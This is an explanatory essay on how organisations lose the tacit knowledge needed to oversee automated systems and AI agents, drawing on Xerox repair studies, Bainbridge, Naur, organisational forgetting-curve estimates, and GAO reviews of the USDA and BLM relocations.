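# How fast institutions lose the tacit knowledge needed to oversee automated systems

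## What is tacit knowledge, and why does checking a machine depend on it?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully state. Organisations rely on it whenever someone has to judge whether a machine is working properly. Many now hand work to AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction), but they still need people who can tell when the agents are wrong. Those people can leave or fall out of practice, and new staff may never learn the job. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied how quickly factories, cockpits and government departments lose this knowledge and how long it takes to rebuild.

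A photocopier fault from the 1980s shows roughly what this knowledge is like. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox who followed its repair technicians on their calls, recorded one technician's account, which Brand retells in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Xerox had fitted its 1075 copier with an improved circuit board. The old board burned out when a dicorotron (one of four parts that manage the electrical fields used in copying) short-circuited. With the new board, the copier instead shut down and displayed the code E053, which indicates a blown circuit breaker and can have many causes. The service manual listed parts to replace for E053, but not the dicorotrons. The technician and a colleague worked on the fault for four hours and solved it only after running the copier to failure repeatedly until a second code, F066, appeared beside the first. The manual's entry for F066 led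 them to the dicorotrons, one of which had failed.

The E053 code didn't look suspicious, because it came from the machine's own diagnostics and the manual had a procedure for it. A technician who had heard the story could doubt the code immediately, but others would keep replacing working parts.

### What people know and cannot say

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins, who later wrote a book on the subject, came to the idea by watching scientists learn to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. Polanyi stressed what is personal in knowledge, while Collins focuses on how knowledge passes through a group, so his version is more useful for thinking about institutions.

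Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten "for no deep reason", perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle, and science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community and sharing its standards, and Collins sees no way at present to make it explicit. In the example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but people who know what others expect of bread must still judge how far a loaf may fall short and be acceptable.

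The warning about E053 was relational knowledge, and one line in the manual would have covered it. Probably much of what offices lose is of this kind. But Collins adds that until someone writes relational knowledge down, it behaves exactly like the other kinds, and a newcomer can get it only from someone who has it. If the expert leaves first, it doesn't help that a sentence would have been enough. Experts also can't simply list what they know before they leave, because they didn't see which parts needed saying.

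### Four stores

Stark (2024), in *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, finds that governments store memory in their files and procedures, in the stories their staff tell, in outside bodies, and in the versions of history that politicians promote. A slightly different division of stores is more useful for the narrower job of checking a machine, and the copier technicians provide an example of each store.

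Individual skill is what one person can do unaided. Orr watched a technician start a call by going through the wastepaper bin and working out from the discarded copies that the fault was not the one the customer had reported. A second store is knowledge of who knows what. Xerox's technicians consulted recognised specialists, known as "tigers", and a technician who did not know which tiger to ask could not get that help. Stark describes the same loss in government, where coordination declines as memory of "who does what and why" shifts. A third store is memory of past cases. Technicians kept this memory in what Orr called war stories, which they told over meals and which never concerned routine repairs. Civil servants similarly remember why a rule looks the way it does. The last store is written records, which include manuals, files, logs and program code.

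Xerox relied almost entirely on written records. According to Orr and Crowfoot, its official position was that technicians only needed to be able to read and to use hand tools. In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid drew on workplace studies to argue that written descriptions of work usually differ fundamentally from how people actually work. Xerox's copier manuals consisted largely of decision trees, which contained nothing that technicians had learned in the field. One technician kept a private sheet of tips for hard problems and hid it from the quality inspectors, because good service officially meant following the manual.

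A fair amount of relational knowledge can be written down. The same technicians valued the schematic diagrams because they could reason from them about cause and effect. Xerox researchers later built a database of tips that technicians wrote and vetted themselves. In a trial in France, they compared 40 technicians who had the database with 40 similar technicians who didn't. After two months, Brand reports, the group with the database had about 10% lower parts costs and about 10% shorter service times. But the database depended on working technicians to write and check the tips. Without them, it would not have covered faults that first appeared after the last technician left.

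### Noticing, diagnosing, intervening

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. To oversee a system, a person must be able to notice that it has gone wrong, work out why, and stop or correct it.

Noticing that something is wrong draws mostly on individual skill and remembered cases. In 2025 the researcher Chris Rudge was reading a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government when he found a citation of a nonexistent book by a Sydney law professor. In remarks to the Associated Press that Fortune (2025) carried, Rudge described knowing "instantaneously" that something was off, because the title was outside the professor's field and Rudge had never heard of the book. A library catalogue could confirm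 the suspicion, but only if a reader was suspicious enough to check.

Diagnosis uses more of the stores of knowledge. In most of the hard repairs Orr watched, the technicians already had the relevant facts and found the answer by reinterpreting them, often in pairs, using earlier cases as a guide. That takes memory of cases, a colleague who can help, and records such as schematics or logs. Intervening again takes skill, either to do the job by hand or to make a repair without breaking something else. It also requires knowing who has the authority to stop the system and who depends on it. An organisation can keep one of these abilities and lose another, so a reviewer may sense that an output is wrong but not know whom to tell.

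In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained what happens to such abilities once a machine does the work that used to exercise them, writing mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skills that operators maintain only by running the plant. When experienced operators change the level of a process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again, and will then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy handling. Taking over also demands more than ordinary skill, because the machine usually hands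 over when something has already gone wrong.

Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge readily only if they use it often. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through acting and seeing what happens, so people do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reported concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

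Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules when it decides faster than a person and uses more variables. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which is the position of Collins's baker.

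Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on earlier studies and gives no rate of loss. Its worst cases also involve time pressure, and Bainbridge concluded that people without that pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A clerk reviewing a benefits decision may have an afternoon, while a control-room operator has minutes, so the material on manual control applies less well to offices than the point about knowledge that grows only through use. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument from automation to training and procedures. It argues that organisations treat the variability of human performance as a defect to remove, although few of their procedures would work without it. The technician with the hidden sheet of tips is an example.

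### Why documents do not fill the gap

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, gives the best-known argument that an organisation's files will not preserve what its people know after they forget it or leave. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, described a team, group A, that had written a compiler (a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run). A second team, group B, wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text, the full documentation, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A.

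Group B sent its planned extensions to group A for review. In several major cases it had overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and had proposed patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure. Later, other programmers in group B's organisation took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

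Naur's explanation is that the programmers had what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a theory. They could do the work, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. They knew which part of the program matched which activity in the world, why each part was as it was, and how a new demand resembled ones the program already met. Naur held that recognising such resemblances is like recognising a face or a tune, and cannot be reduced to rules. He therefore called a program "dead" once its team had dissolved, and considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone.

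That last claim goes further than the evidence, which consists of two cases from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew. Group B did build a working compiler, with help, and Naur granted that a new team nearly always has some contact with the old team's understanding. The cases do support a weaker claim, which is enough for oversight: an able and motivated team with excellent documents made serious mistakes that it could not see, and people with the theory saw them at once.

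### Measuring a reviewer

Two rates describe how well someone notices errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. In an invented example, an experienced reviewer, a novice, and someone who approves everything unread each receive the same 1,000 outputs from a system, 20 of which are wrong.

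| Reviewer | Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged (of 980) | Errors let through | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 18 (hit rate 90%) | 49 (false-alarm rate 5%) | 2 | 94.9% |
| Novice | 8 (hit rate 40%) | 98 (false-alarm rate 10%) | 12 | 89.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98.0% |

The novice misses six times as many errors as the expert, but if someone corrects every flagged error, 99.8% of outputs are right after the expert's review and 98.8% after the novice's, a gap of one percentage point. The person who reads nothing has the highest share of correct verdicts and is also the fastest. Either rate alone is also misleading, since a reviewer who flags every output has a perfect hit rate. Calculating a hit rate also requires someone to know which 20 outputs were wrong, so a capable checker must already exist somewhere else.

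### Three routes of loss

When experienced people leave, which is how programs die in Naur's account, an institution loses several kinds of knowledge at once. Each person takes a skill and a memory of past cases, and their colleagues lose someone they knew to ask.

People who stay in their jobs stop practising, so their skill fades even though they keep their job titles and many of their stories. Experiments have begun to measure how fast this happens.

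When a machine handles the easy cases, newcomers never learn the job because they lose the work on which their predecessors trained. Mitchell and colleagues expect this with AI agents, whose users may never develop the foundations of expertise in the tasks they delegate. Their position paper bases this largely on studies of earlier automation and of chatbots. Of the ways institutions lose tacit knowledge, this one takes the longest to notice, because everything looks normal until the last people who learned the old way retire.

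Stark notes that forgetting can free an agency from bad habits, and cites a proposal that performance rises with moderate staff turnover but falls at higher rates. Losing an overseer's knowledge is less likely to help, though, because the automated system keeps running whether or not anyone understands it.

That is also why ordinary output figures are a poor guide. Naur noted that a dead program may keep producing useful results, and that its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Bainbridge wrote that automatic controls can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for a drift until it can no longer be corrected. When Xerox's technicians could not find a fault, they swapped parts until it went away. They disliked doing this because the customer got a working copier but nobody learned anything. In a count of completed repairs, that call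 would look the same as a real diagnosis.

Error counts include only the errors someone caught. As reviewers get worse, the number of reported errors can fall, and a manager may well take this as a sign that the machine has improved. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports a related concern among bank leaders that staff will miss the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time. Meanwhile, throughput and cost per case improve as soon as the experienced staff are off the payroll. Stark doubts that anyone can quantify how much an institution remembers, although researchers have estimated rates of forgetting indirectly from production records.

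## How fast do organisations forget?

Most of those production records come from factories and shipyards that counted the labour hours spent on each unit. Aircraft makers noticed in the 1930s that the hours per airframe fell as the total number built rose, and researchers have since found the same pattern, called the learning curve, in scores of studies. The curve usually relates performance to cumulative output, meaning everything the firm has ever made. López and Suñé note in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that cumulative output can never fall, so a firm described this way can only improve.

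Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, gives reasons to doubt that knowledge simply accumulates: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete, and social networks decay. Organisational forgetting is the resulting decline in the value of an organisation's accumulated experience.

### A stock that leaks

In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that can shrink. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, write the model roughly like this:

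E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the firm's useful experience at the end of period t, and q(t) is the new experience it gained during that period, usually measured in units produced. The retention rate, λ, is the share of last period's experience that is still useful, and the forgetting rate is 1 − λ. If λ is 1, the firm forgets nothing and E(t) is just cumulative output.

Nobody can observe E directly, so researchers infer λ from performance. They assume a relationship such as:

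ln(cost per unit) = a − b × ln E(t) + other factors

The number b measures how much experience helps. For any trial value of λ, the researcher can calculate the history of E from the output records and compare the predicted costs with the actual ones. A program adjusts λ and b together to find the closest fit.

Estimating λ this way works well only if output goes up and down. Suppose two yards have each built 120 ships. One built them over the past year, and the other built them the year before and then stood idle. If λ is 1, they have the same experience and should have similar costs. If the idle yard restarts with higher costs, a λ below 1 fits better. But anything else that changed during the idle year, such as worn-out equipment or a new design, will also lower the estimate of λ unless the researcher has data on it.

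Some retention rates are monthly and others quarterly, so half-lives are easier to compare. If the retention rate is λ per period, λⁿ of the stock is left after n periods with no new experience, and half is left when n = ln(0.5)/ln(λ). A yard that loses 25% of its experience a month has a λ of 0.75, so its half-life is −0.693/−0.288, or 2.4 months. After a year without work, 0.75¹² of the stock remains, or about 3%.

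If a yard keeps building 100 units a month with the same λ, its stock settles at 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400 units, because the experience it gains each month then equals what it loses. If output falls to 50 a month, the stock falls towards 200 units, getting halfway there in the first 2.4 months. The firm then has less useful experience than before, even if all its staff are still there. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports that this is why some economists worry that a production slowdown in a recession could hurt productivity well after the recession ends.

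### Ships, pizzas and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied the model to the yards that mass-produced Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. According to César Hidalgo's summary, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, they found that knowledge decayed by about 15% to 25% a month, which gives a half-life of 2.4 to 4.3 months.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the wartime programme using data from primary sources at the National Archives. The estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". The archive data also allowed Thompson to control for changes in the mix of products. A yard will probably need more hours when it switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, and without this control those extra hours would be counted as forgetting.

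Later writers disagree about what rate to take from Thompson's paper. Hidalgo gives 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% of the stock of knowledge after a year. David and Brachet say that 35% survives a year, or a loss of about 8% a month. Estimates for the best-known case in this literature range from a half-life of about ten weeks to no forgetting at all. Treating the original 25% a month as a constant for organisations in general would be a mistake.

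Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied a much simpler product, pizza. They collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by 10 franchisees of the same corporation. Unit costs fell significantly as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge depreciated quickly. David and Brachet put the share of knowledge that survives a year at 5%.

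C. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study used Lockheed's production data for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it built in the 1970s and early 1980s. Lockheed's output fell steeply and later recovered, as the method requires. According to David and Brachet, about 60% of the experience remained after a year.

The table converts these figures, along with David and Brachet's own estimate for ambulance companies, to a common scale.

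| Setting | Study | Experience left after a year with no new work | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty shipyards | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3% to 14% | 2.4 to 4.3 months |
| Liberty shipyards, archive data | Thompson | 35% to 100%, depending on the account | 8 months or longer |
| Pizza stores | Darr, Argote and Epple | 5% | 3 months |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 24% | 6 months |
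| Lockheed airliners | Benkard | 60% | 16 months |

Some of the spread is probably real. Darr, Argote and Epple suggested that staff turnover may be one reason pizza stores forget so quickly. David and Brachet suspect that service firms are less able than manufacturers to guard against forgetting, though they call for more studies of services.

Some of it comes from the method, because λ in factory data combines departures, forgetting by people who stay, and adaptation to new technology. If a yard buys welding equipment that makes an old technique useless, experience with that technique stops helping and λ falls, even though every welder still remembers it.

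Where the knowledge is held also matters. In a 2013 study of a car assembly plant, Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson measured learning by the fall in defects per car. Workers were important in discovering problems, but most of the resulting knowledge ended up in the plant and its systems. When the plant added a second shift, the new shift almost immediately built cars with about as few defects as the first.

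This helps prevent defects in cars, but it is less helpful for oversight, because workers don't learn what was wrong with the old tool just by using a corrected one. The plant may have kept the correction even though most of its workers never learned the reasoning behind it, and somebody still has to diagnose the fault if the correction stops working.

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) found a similar difference among 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Knowledge embedded in technology depreciated less than knowledge embedded in routines or people. An organisation that relies on its people's judgement, as the Xerox repair service did, is therefore likely to forget faster than one that can build what it learns into its equipment.

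### Stayers, leavers and entrants

The basic model pools all of a firm's experience. Work done by a veteran who left last month counts as much as work done by one who stayed or by a new recruit. Most researchers had little choice but to model it this way because they had no records of individual workers.

David and Brachet did have such records, for ambulance crews in Mississippi. They built paramedics' work histories from about 613,000 emergency runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005. They then estimated forgetting from the runs of 2001 to 2005, the years for which the state had detailed treatment data. They measured experience as the number of injury runs a paramedic had attended, counted in rolling 91-day periods, and performance as the time from the alert to the patient's delivery at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

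Ambulances suit this kind of study because dispatchers send the nearest available crew, so paramedics do not choose their patients. David and Brachet found that paramedics' experience was unrelated to most recorded features of the patient and the scene. A surgeon with a good reputation, by contrast, may attract harder cases, which would make experience look less useful than it is.

They divide a company's experience into three parts, each with its own parameter:

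- **Stayers** keep a share λ of their past experience each quarter, and their recent runs count in full.
- **Leavers** take most of their experience with them. The company keeps a share γ of it in the first quarter after they go, and the remainder shrinks by the same factor every quarter after that.
- **Entrants** add their own recent runs, multiplied by μ. If μ is below 1, a newcomer's run teaches the company less than an established paramedic's run does.

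If γ equals λ and μ equals 1, this reduces to the basic model. So the basic model in effect assumes that it makes no difference to a company whether its paramedics stay or leave.

David and Brachet's basic model gave a quarterly retention rate of 0.699, which leaves about 24% after a year. That rate was an average across stayers and leavers, whom they then modelled separately. The quarterly rate was 0.771 for stayers (λ), a half-life of eight months, and 0.369 for leavers (γ), a half-life of about two months.

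Skill decay among paramedics who stay is 1 − 0.771, or 0.229 a quarter. The additional loss when someone leaves is 0.771 − 0.369, or 0.402, so turnover has roughly twice the effect of skill decay. The estimate of μ was 1.34, but its standard error of 1.67 is too large to show whether newcomers' runs count for more or less than those of established staff. Using all three parameters, and assuming that a novice replaces an average paramedic, David and Brachet attribute 62% of organisational forgetting to turnover.

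Suppose a company has 100 units of experience and the people who hold half of it resign on the same day. One quarter later, not counting any new runs, the stayers' 50 units are worth about 39 and the leavers' 50 about 18, for a total of 57. If everyone had stayed, the total would be 77. After a full year, the total is about 19 with the resignations and 35 without them, so the company forgets a good deal even if nobody leaves, and the resignations nearly halve what is left.

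The two-to-one ratio is less certain than the finding that both kinds of loss occur. It comes from comparing each ambulance district with itself over time. When David and Brachet compared companies across districts instead, the estimates for turnover and skill decay were about equal, at 0.34 and 0.35. The comparison within districts is probably better, because small companies tend to serve rural areas, where journeys are longer. But the ratio is only a rough guide for other kinds of work.

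These rates measure the loss of useful experience, and performance can fall much less. David and Brachet found that a paramedic with 50% more experience took about 40 seconds less per run. On their estimates, someone who lost three quarters of their useful experience would take about 5% longer, or roughly two minutes on an average run, which may still matter to a badly injured patient.

Two further checks support the analysis. Paramedics' experience had no detectable effect on how long dispatchers took to alert them, a delay paramedics cannot influence. An effect there would have meant that something other than learning was driving the results. David and Brachet also found little evidence that attending medical emergencies, such as strokes, made paramedics faster at dealing with injuries. Experience of related work may therefore be a poor substitute for experience of the work itself, although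 the protocols for the two kinds of emergency differ.

### Why earlier studies missed turnover

Argote, Beckman and Epple found that hiring and firing in the shipyards did not contribute significantly to changes in productivity. Darr, Argote and Epple could not confirm an effect of turnover in the pizza stores either. The apparent conflict with the ambulance study may arise because the earlier researchers had only firm-level measures of turnover. David and Brachet point out that a company that loses a highly experienced paramedic can record the same turnover rate as one that loses a beginner. When they added hiring and separation rates to their own model, they could infer almost nothing from them about how much experience the companies had lost. Any organisation that reports only how many people left likewise gives little indication of how much experience it lost.

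López and Suñé suspected that earlier researchers had left too much time between observations. Productivity might fall sharply after a wave of hiring and recover before the next measurement. So they followed one production line shift by shift, for 225 shifts between April 2005 and May 2006, and recorded who was working and how long each person had done the job.

The line cut salted codfish at ten identical stations, each with a mechanical saw. The job required little technical knowledge, but newcomers worked slowly because they were afraid of the blade. Demand was highly seasonal and the fish was perishable, so the company brought in temporary workers at busy times. At first, about three permanent employees did the cutting. The company then moved permanent staff over from other jobs and hired nine temporary workers who came and went, which raised the number to between six and ten. Later it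 settled at five or six, including only one temporary worker, who had already worked more than 60 shifts. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed essentially the same throughout.

Productivity fell even as the line's cumulative output rose, which contradicts an ordinary learning curve. López and Suñé found that the forgetting was entirely episodic, occurring with abrupt turnover rather than gradually.

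Their measure of experience shows how this can happen overnight. They counted each worker's shifts up to a maximum of 100, after which further learning was marginal, and averaged the counts across the line. If three beginners join three workers with 100 shifts each, the average drops from 100 to 50 on the first morning, even though the veterans have forgotten nothing and cut fish as well as before.

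This is arguably dilution rather than forgetting. López and Suñé define forgetting as a fall in average experience, so hiring beginners counts as forgetting. The productivity figures don't depend on that definition, but they come from one manual line in one company, where much of the problem was a reasonable fear of injury. Still, dilution matters in any job where people work alone. If an office assigns each case to a single reviewer, a beginner's cases get only a beginner's judgement, even if the office has many experts.

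The episodes also show a weakness in using a constant λ. A yearly rate describes gradual loss well enough, but when an organisation's staff changes all at once, it treats a loss that may have happened in a week as if it were spread over twelve months.

### Speed, cost and output

These studies measure how quickly, cheaply or well a firm produces something, and none measures whether people can detect a machine's errors. Production can improve while people get worse at noticing that something is wrong, and vice versa.

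*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examines Calship, one of the largest yards in the Liberty ship programme, where output per worker rose impressively. Much of the rise went along with heavier investment in equipment and with lower quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures that threatened the lives of its crew. Judged by output per worker alone, the yard would have seemed to be learning fast.

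The ambulance data have a similar gap. Mississippi did not systematically collect hospital discharge records, so David and Brachet could not check whether experienced crews saved more lives or improved other patient outcomes. A paramedic who quickly reached the wrong diagnosis would score well on their measure. They argue that a shorter time is better, other things being equal, which is reasonable for ambulances but would be a bad assumption about someone whose job is to check a machine.

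Quality data are closer to what an overseer does, and they show slower forgetting. Agrawal and Muthulingam analysed 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at the car suppliers. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains they had made through ordinary experience and 13% of the gains from deliberate initiatives. If those rates held steady, the half-lives would be about four and five years, far longer than any in the table except for the possibility that Liberty shipbuilders forgot nothing.

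They also found that gains from process improvement depreciated, while gains from quality assurance did not. That is the most encouraging result here for oversight, since quality assurance includes checking finished work. A plausible explanation is that an inspection step, once part of the procedure, keeps catching the faults it was designed to catch. It would not necessarily catch a fault nobody had anticipated. The study also measured the quality of suppliers' products rather than the share of faults that inspectors missed.

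Estimating λ for oversight would require a different measure of experience from the one used for shipbuilding, where q(t) is the number of ships built. For someone who checks a machine, q(t) is closer to the number of faults that person has diagnosed. Performance would be measured by the hit rate and false-alarm rate on outputs whose errors are already known. Units of output are a poor substitute for either measure, because a system can process thousands of cases correctly without giving anyone practice at recognising an error.

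## What happens to an agency that loses much of its staff quickly?

In June 2019 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) told most of the staff at two of its research agencies that their jobs would move from Washington, D.C., to Kansas City. They had about four months to decide whether to go, and more than half of them left the agencies instead. The agencies kept their duties and files, so the move is close to a test of what an institution can do with its records but without many of its people.

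The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study food, farming and rural life. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in research and education grants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Agency Relocations* (2022) uses personnel, publication and grant records from ERS and NIFA to track both agencies through their move.

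### Four months' notice

The Economic Research Service (ERS) and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) each had more than 300 permanent full-time staff in 2016. By September 2018, a month after USDA announced that it would move both agencies out of the capital region, ERS had 273 and NIFA had 288. By July 2020 each had about 150.

USDA's own briefing documents estimated that 65% to 75% of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area. But GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that the department's economic analysis, which projected savings of more than $300 million over 15 years, left out the costs of attrition and disruption.

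Staff could wait until the day the move took effect to decide whether to go, and officials gave this as a reason USDA had not planned for the changes in its workforce. The late deadline must also have made handovers difficult, because managers could not know whose knowledge they needed to collect. The agencies had no written long-term staffing plan either. Their officials said the department had asked agencies in May 2017 to stop producing detailed ones, but gave GAO no explanation for the request.

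Losing managers made rebuilding harder. ERS had 32 managers and supervisors in September 2018 and 20 in September 2020. Officials told GAO that too few managers were left to help decide whom to hire.

### What fell and what recovered

ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, a drop officials attributed to the loss of staff. Its output of outlook reports, which are short-term market forecasts that take about four weeks to prepare, held steady. The law requires these forecasts, so ERS put them ahead of its other work, including in-depth research that can take up to two years.

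Someone who read only the agency's outlook reports would not have known it was in trouble. A decline in checking could easily go unnoticed in the same way. If the law requires an office to issue decisions but not to review them, a short-staffed office will probably cut the review first.

NIFA's median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days for proposals submitted in fiscal 2018 to 235 days for those submitted in fiscal 2019. By the end of March 2020, the agency had funded 53% of the 2019 grants, the lowest share since at least 2015.

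NIFA's other main grants, called capacity grants, go to universities and states under formulas set in law. These were delayed too, even though nobody has to choose between applicants. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal 2019. By 31 March 2020 it had not made any payments on that year's capacity grants. In earlier years, it had made payments on between a third and all of them by that date. NIFA hired four replacements between September and December 2019 and three more in February and March, and occasionally borrowed five budget staff from another USDA agency. Nearly all the grants were paid by the end of May, about two months late. New staff learning the job may have caused some of the delay, but the posts had also been empty for months, and GAO's figures don't show how much each contributed.

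Output had largely recovered by the end of fiscal 2021, two years after the move. ERS published about as many research reports as it had in the few years before. NIFA sent out capacity grants on time and processed the competitive proposals due in fiscal 2020 faster than those of any of the previous five years. Staff numbers had also mostly recovered, but the staff's overall level of experience had not.

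| Permanent full-time staff | ERS, September 2018 | ERS, September 2021 | NIFA, September 2018 | NIFA, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 273 | 246 | 288 | 246 |
| More than two years at the agency | 229 | 83 | 236 | 51 |
| Share with two years or less | 16% | 66% | 18% | 79% |

Over those three years, total staff fell by 10% at ERS and 15% at NIFA, while staff with more than two years' service fell by 64% and 78%. Even the 83 longer-serving staff left at ERS and the 51 at NIFA may include a few people who joined shortly before the move.

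It may be partly true that the lost experience hadn't mattered much, since NIFA was processing grants faster than ever when four out of five of its staff were new. Years at an agency are a crude measure of what someone knows, and an economist arriving from a university may already understand farm markets very well. NIFA also relies on panels of outside scientists to review competitive proposals, so much of the expert judgement never came from its own staff.

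But there are other reasons why output could recover before know-how did. NIFA had 17 grants management specialists in September 2018 and 29 three years later, so more people were doing the paperwork. An ERS research report can take two years, so some of those published in 2021 may have begun under people who had since left.

The larger problem is that GAO measured productivity only by the number of ERS reports and the time NIFA took to process grants. It did not assess whether the reports were as sound as before, or whether new grants staff noticed problems their predecessors would have noticed. Approving grants without reading the applications would have shortened NIFA's processing time.

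Remote work helped fill the posts. USDA let staff work from home during the pandemic, and in November 2021 it adopted a policy that let agencies recruit for some jobs without requiring people to live near an office. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, and its officials thought these jobs attracted more candidates. By June 2022 ERS had 285 permanent staff and NIFA had 323. NIFA rebuilt its staff partly by dropping the location requirement that had led many staff to leave, though most of this hiring came after output had recovered.

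GAO made eight recommendations, including that both agencies write down succession plans, and still listed all eight as open in March 2025.

### The Bureau of Land Management

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land mainly in the western states, announced a similar move in July 2019. It would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and many headquarters jobs to other western offices. According to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021), 176 people had to relocate and only 41, or 23%, agreed to. Vacant headquarters posts rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020, then fell to 142 by May 2021. That September, 13 months after the bureau completed the move, the government announced that the national headquarters would return to Washington.

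GAO interviewed 13 managers who had worked at the bureau since at least 2016, but did not measure the bureau's output. The managers described damage that a count of reports would miss. Most said that vacancies in important headquarters posts had delayed new guidance or clarification of existing guidance. One office had sometimes relied on outdated guidance to make decisions. One manager said that the bureau could no longer give informed comments on proposed rules and legislation because the people who knew the laws and regulations had left. Some people had left without writing down how to do their jobs.

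The move also weakened offices that had not moved, because the bureau filled gaps at headquarters by borrowing staff from its state offices. Some managers said the borrowing helped cover the shortages, but almost all said that relying on it more had hurt their own office's performance. One described a ripple effect, in which each loan to headquarters left a state or field office short of staff.

One manager said their office did cope. It had kept good records, run training events to prepare successors, and asked the state offices for help. However, GAO warned that its 13 interviews could not be generalized to the whole staff.

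The move does not explain all of the experience lost at headquarters. Between January 2016 and January 2021, the number of staff with at least 25 years in the Interior Department, the bureau's parent, fell by 34% at headquarters. It also fell by 29% in the state offices, where total staffing stayed fairly steady, and by 41% in the Arizona office. Some state staff took promotions to headquarters, which would narrow the gap between headquarters and the state offices. Still, the bureau was evidently losing veterans everywhere, probably through retirement, and hiring restrictions made them harder to replace.

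### When does turnover do harm?

Both relocations overlapped with the pandemic, and GAO had no comparison group of similar agencies that had not moved. Studies that cover many places at once can better separate the effect of turnover from the effects of other events.

Brazil offers unusually good evidence because a new mayor there can replace many municipal staff. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with others where it narrowly won. Because the elections were close, the two groups should be similar in other respects. A change of party brought in new staff at both managerial and lower levels, and test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. That would move a median pupil down two or three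 percentiles. A change of party made no difference to scores in local schools that the municipality did not run.

The comparison with other local schools makes it unlikely that a wider change in the town caused the loss. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of turnover, since a new party may also change how it runs its schools. But the study measured something close to the quality of a service, and found a loss that would not have shown up in a count of lessons taught.

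Turnover hurts some organisations more than others. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, studied this variation in information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies between fiscal 2015 and 2021. Hong theorised that an agency's structure can preserve knowledge about a task even when the people who do it leave. The study focused on how far each agency concentrated authority under its chief information officer and how far it had standardised its tasks.

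Hong linked turnover among technology staff to project delays. Two features reduced the delays associated with turnover, especially when people left by choice and when those leaving were managers.

Well-run agencies may have had both stronger central control and fewer delays, since agencies did not adopt these structures at random. The result still fits the car plant where most of the learning ended up in the plant's systems and a new shift could use it at once. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because a standard procedure can keep a project on schedule without helping anyone notice that it is a bad idea.

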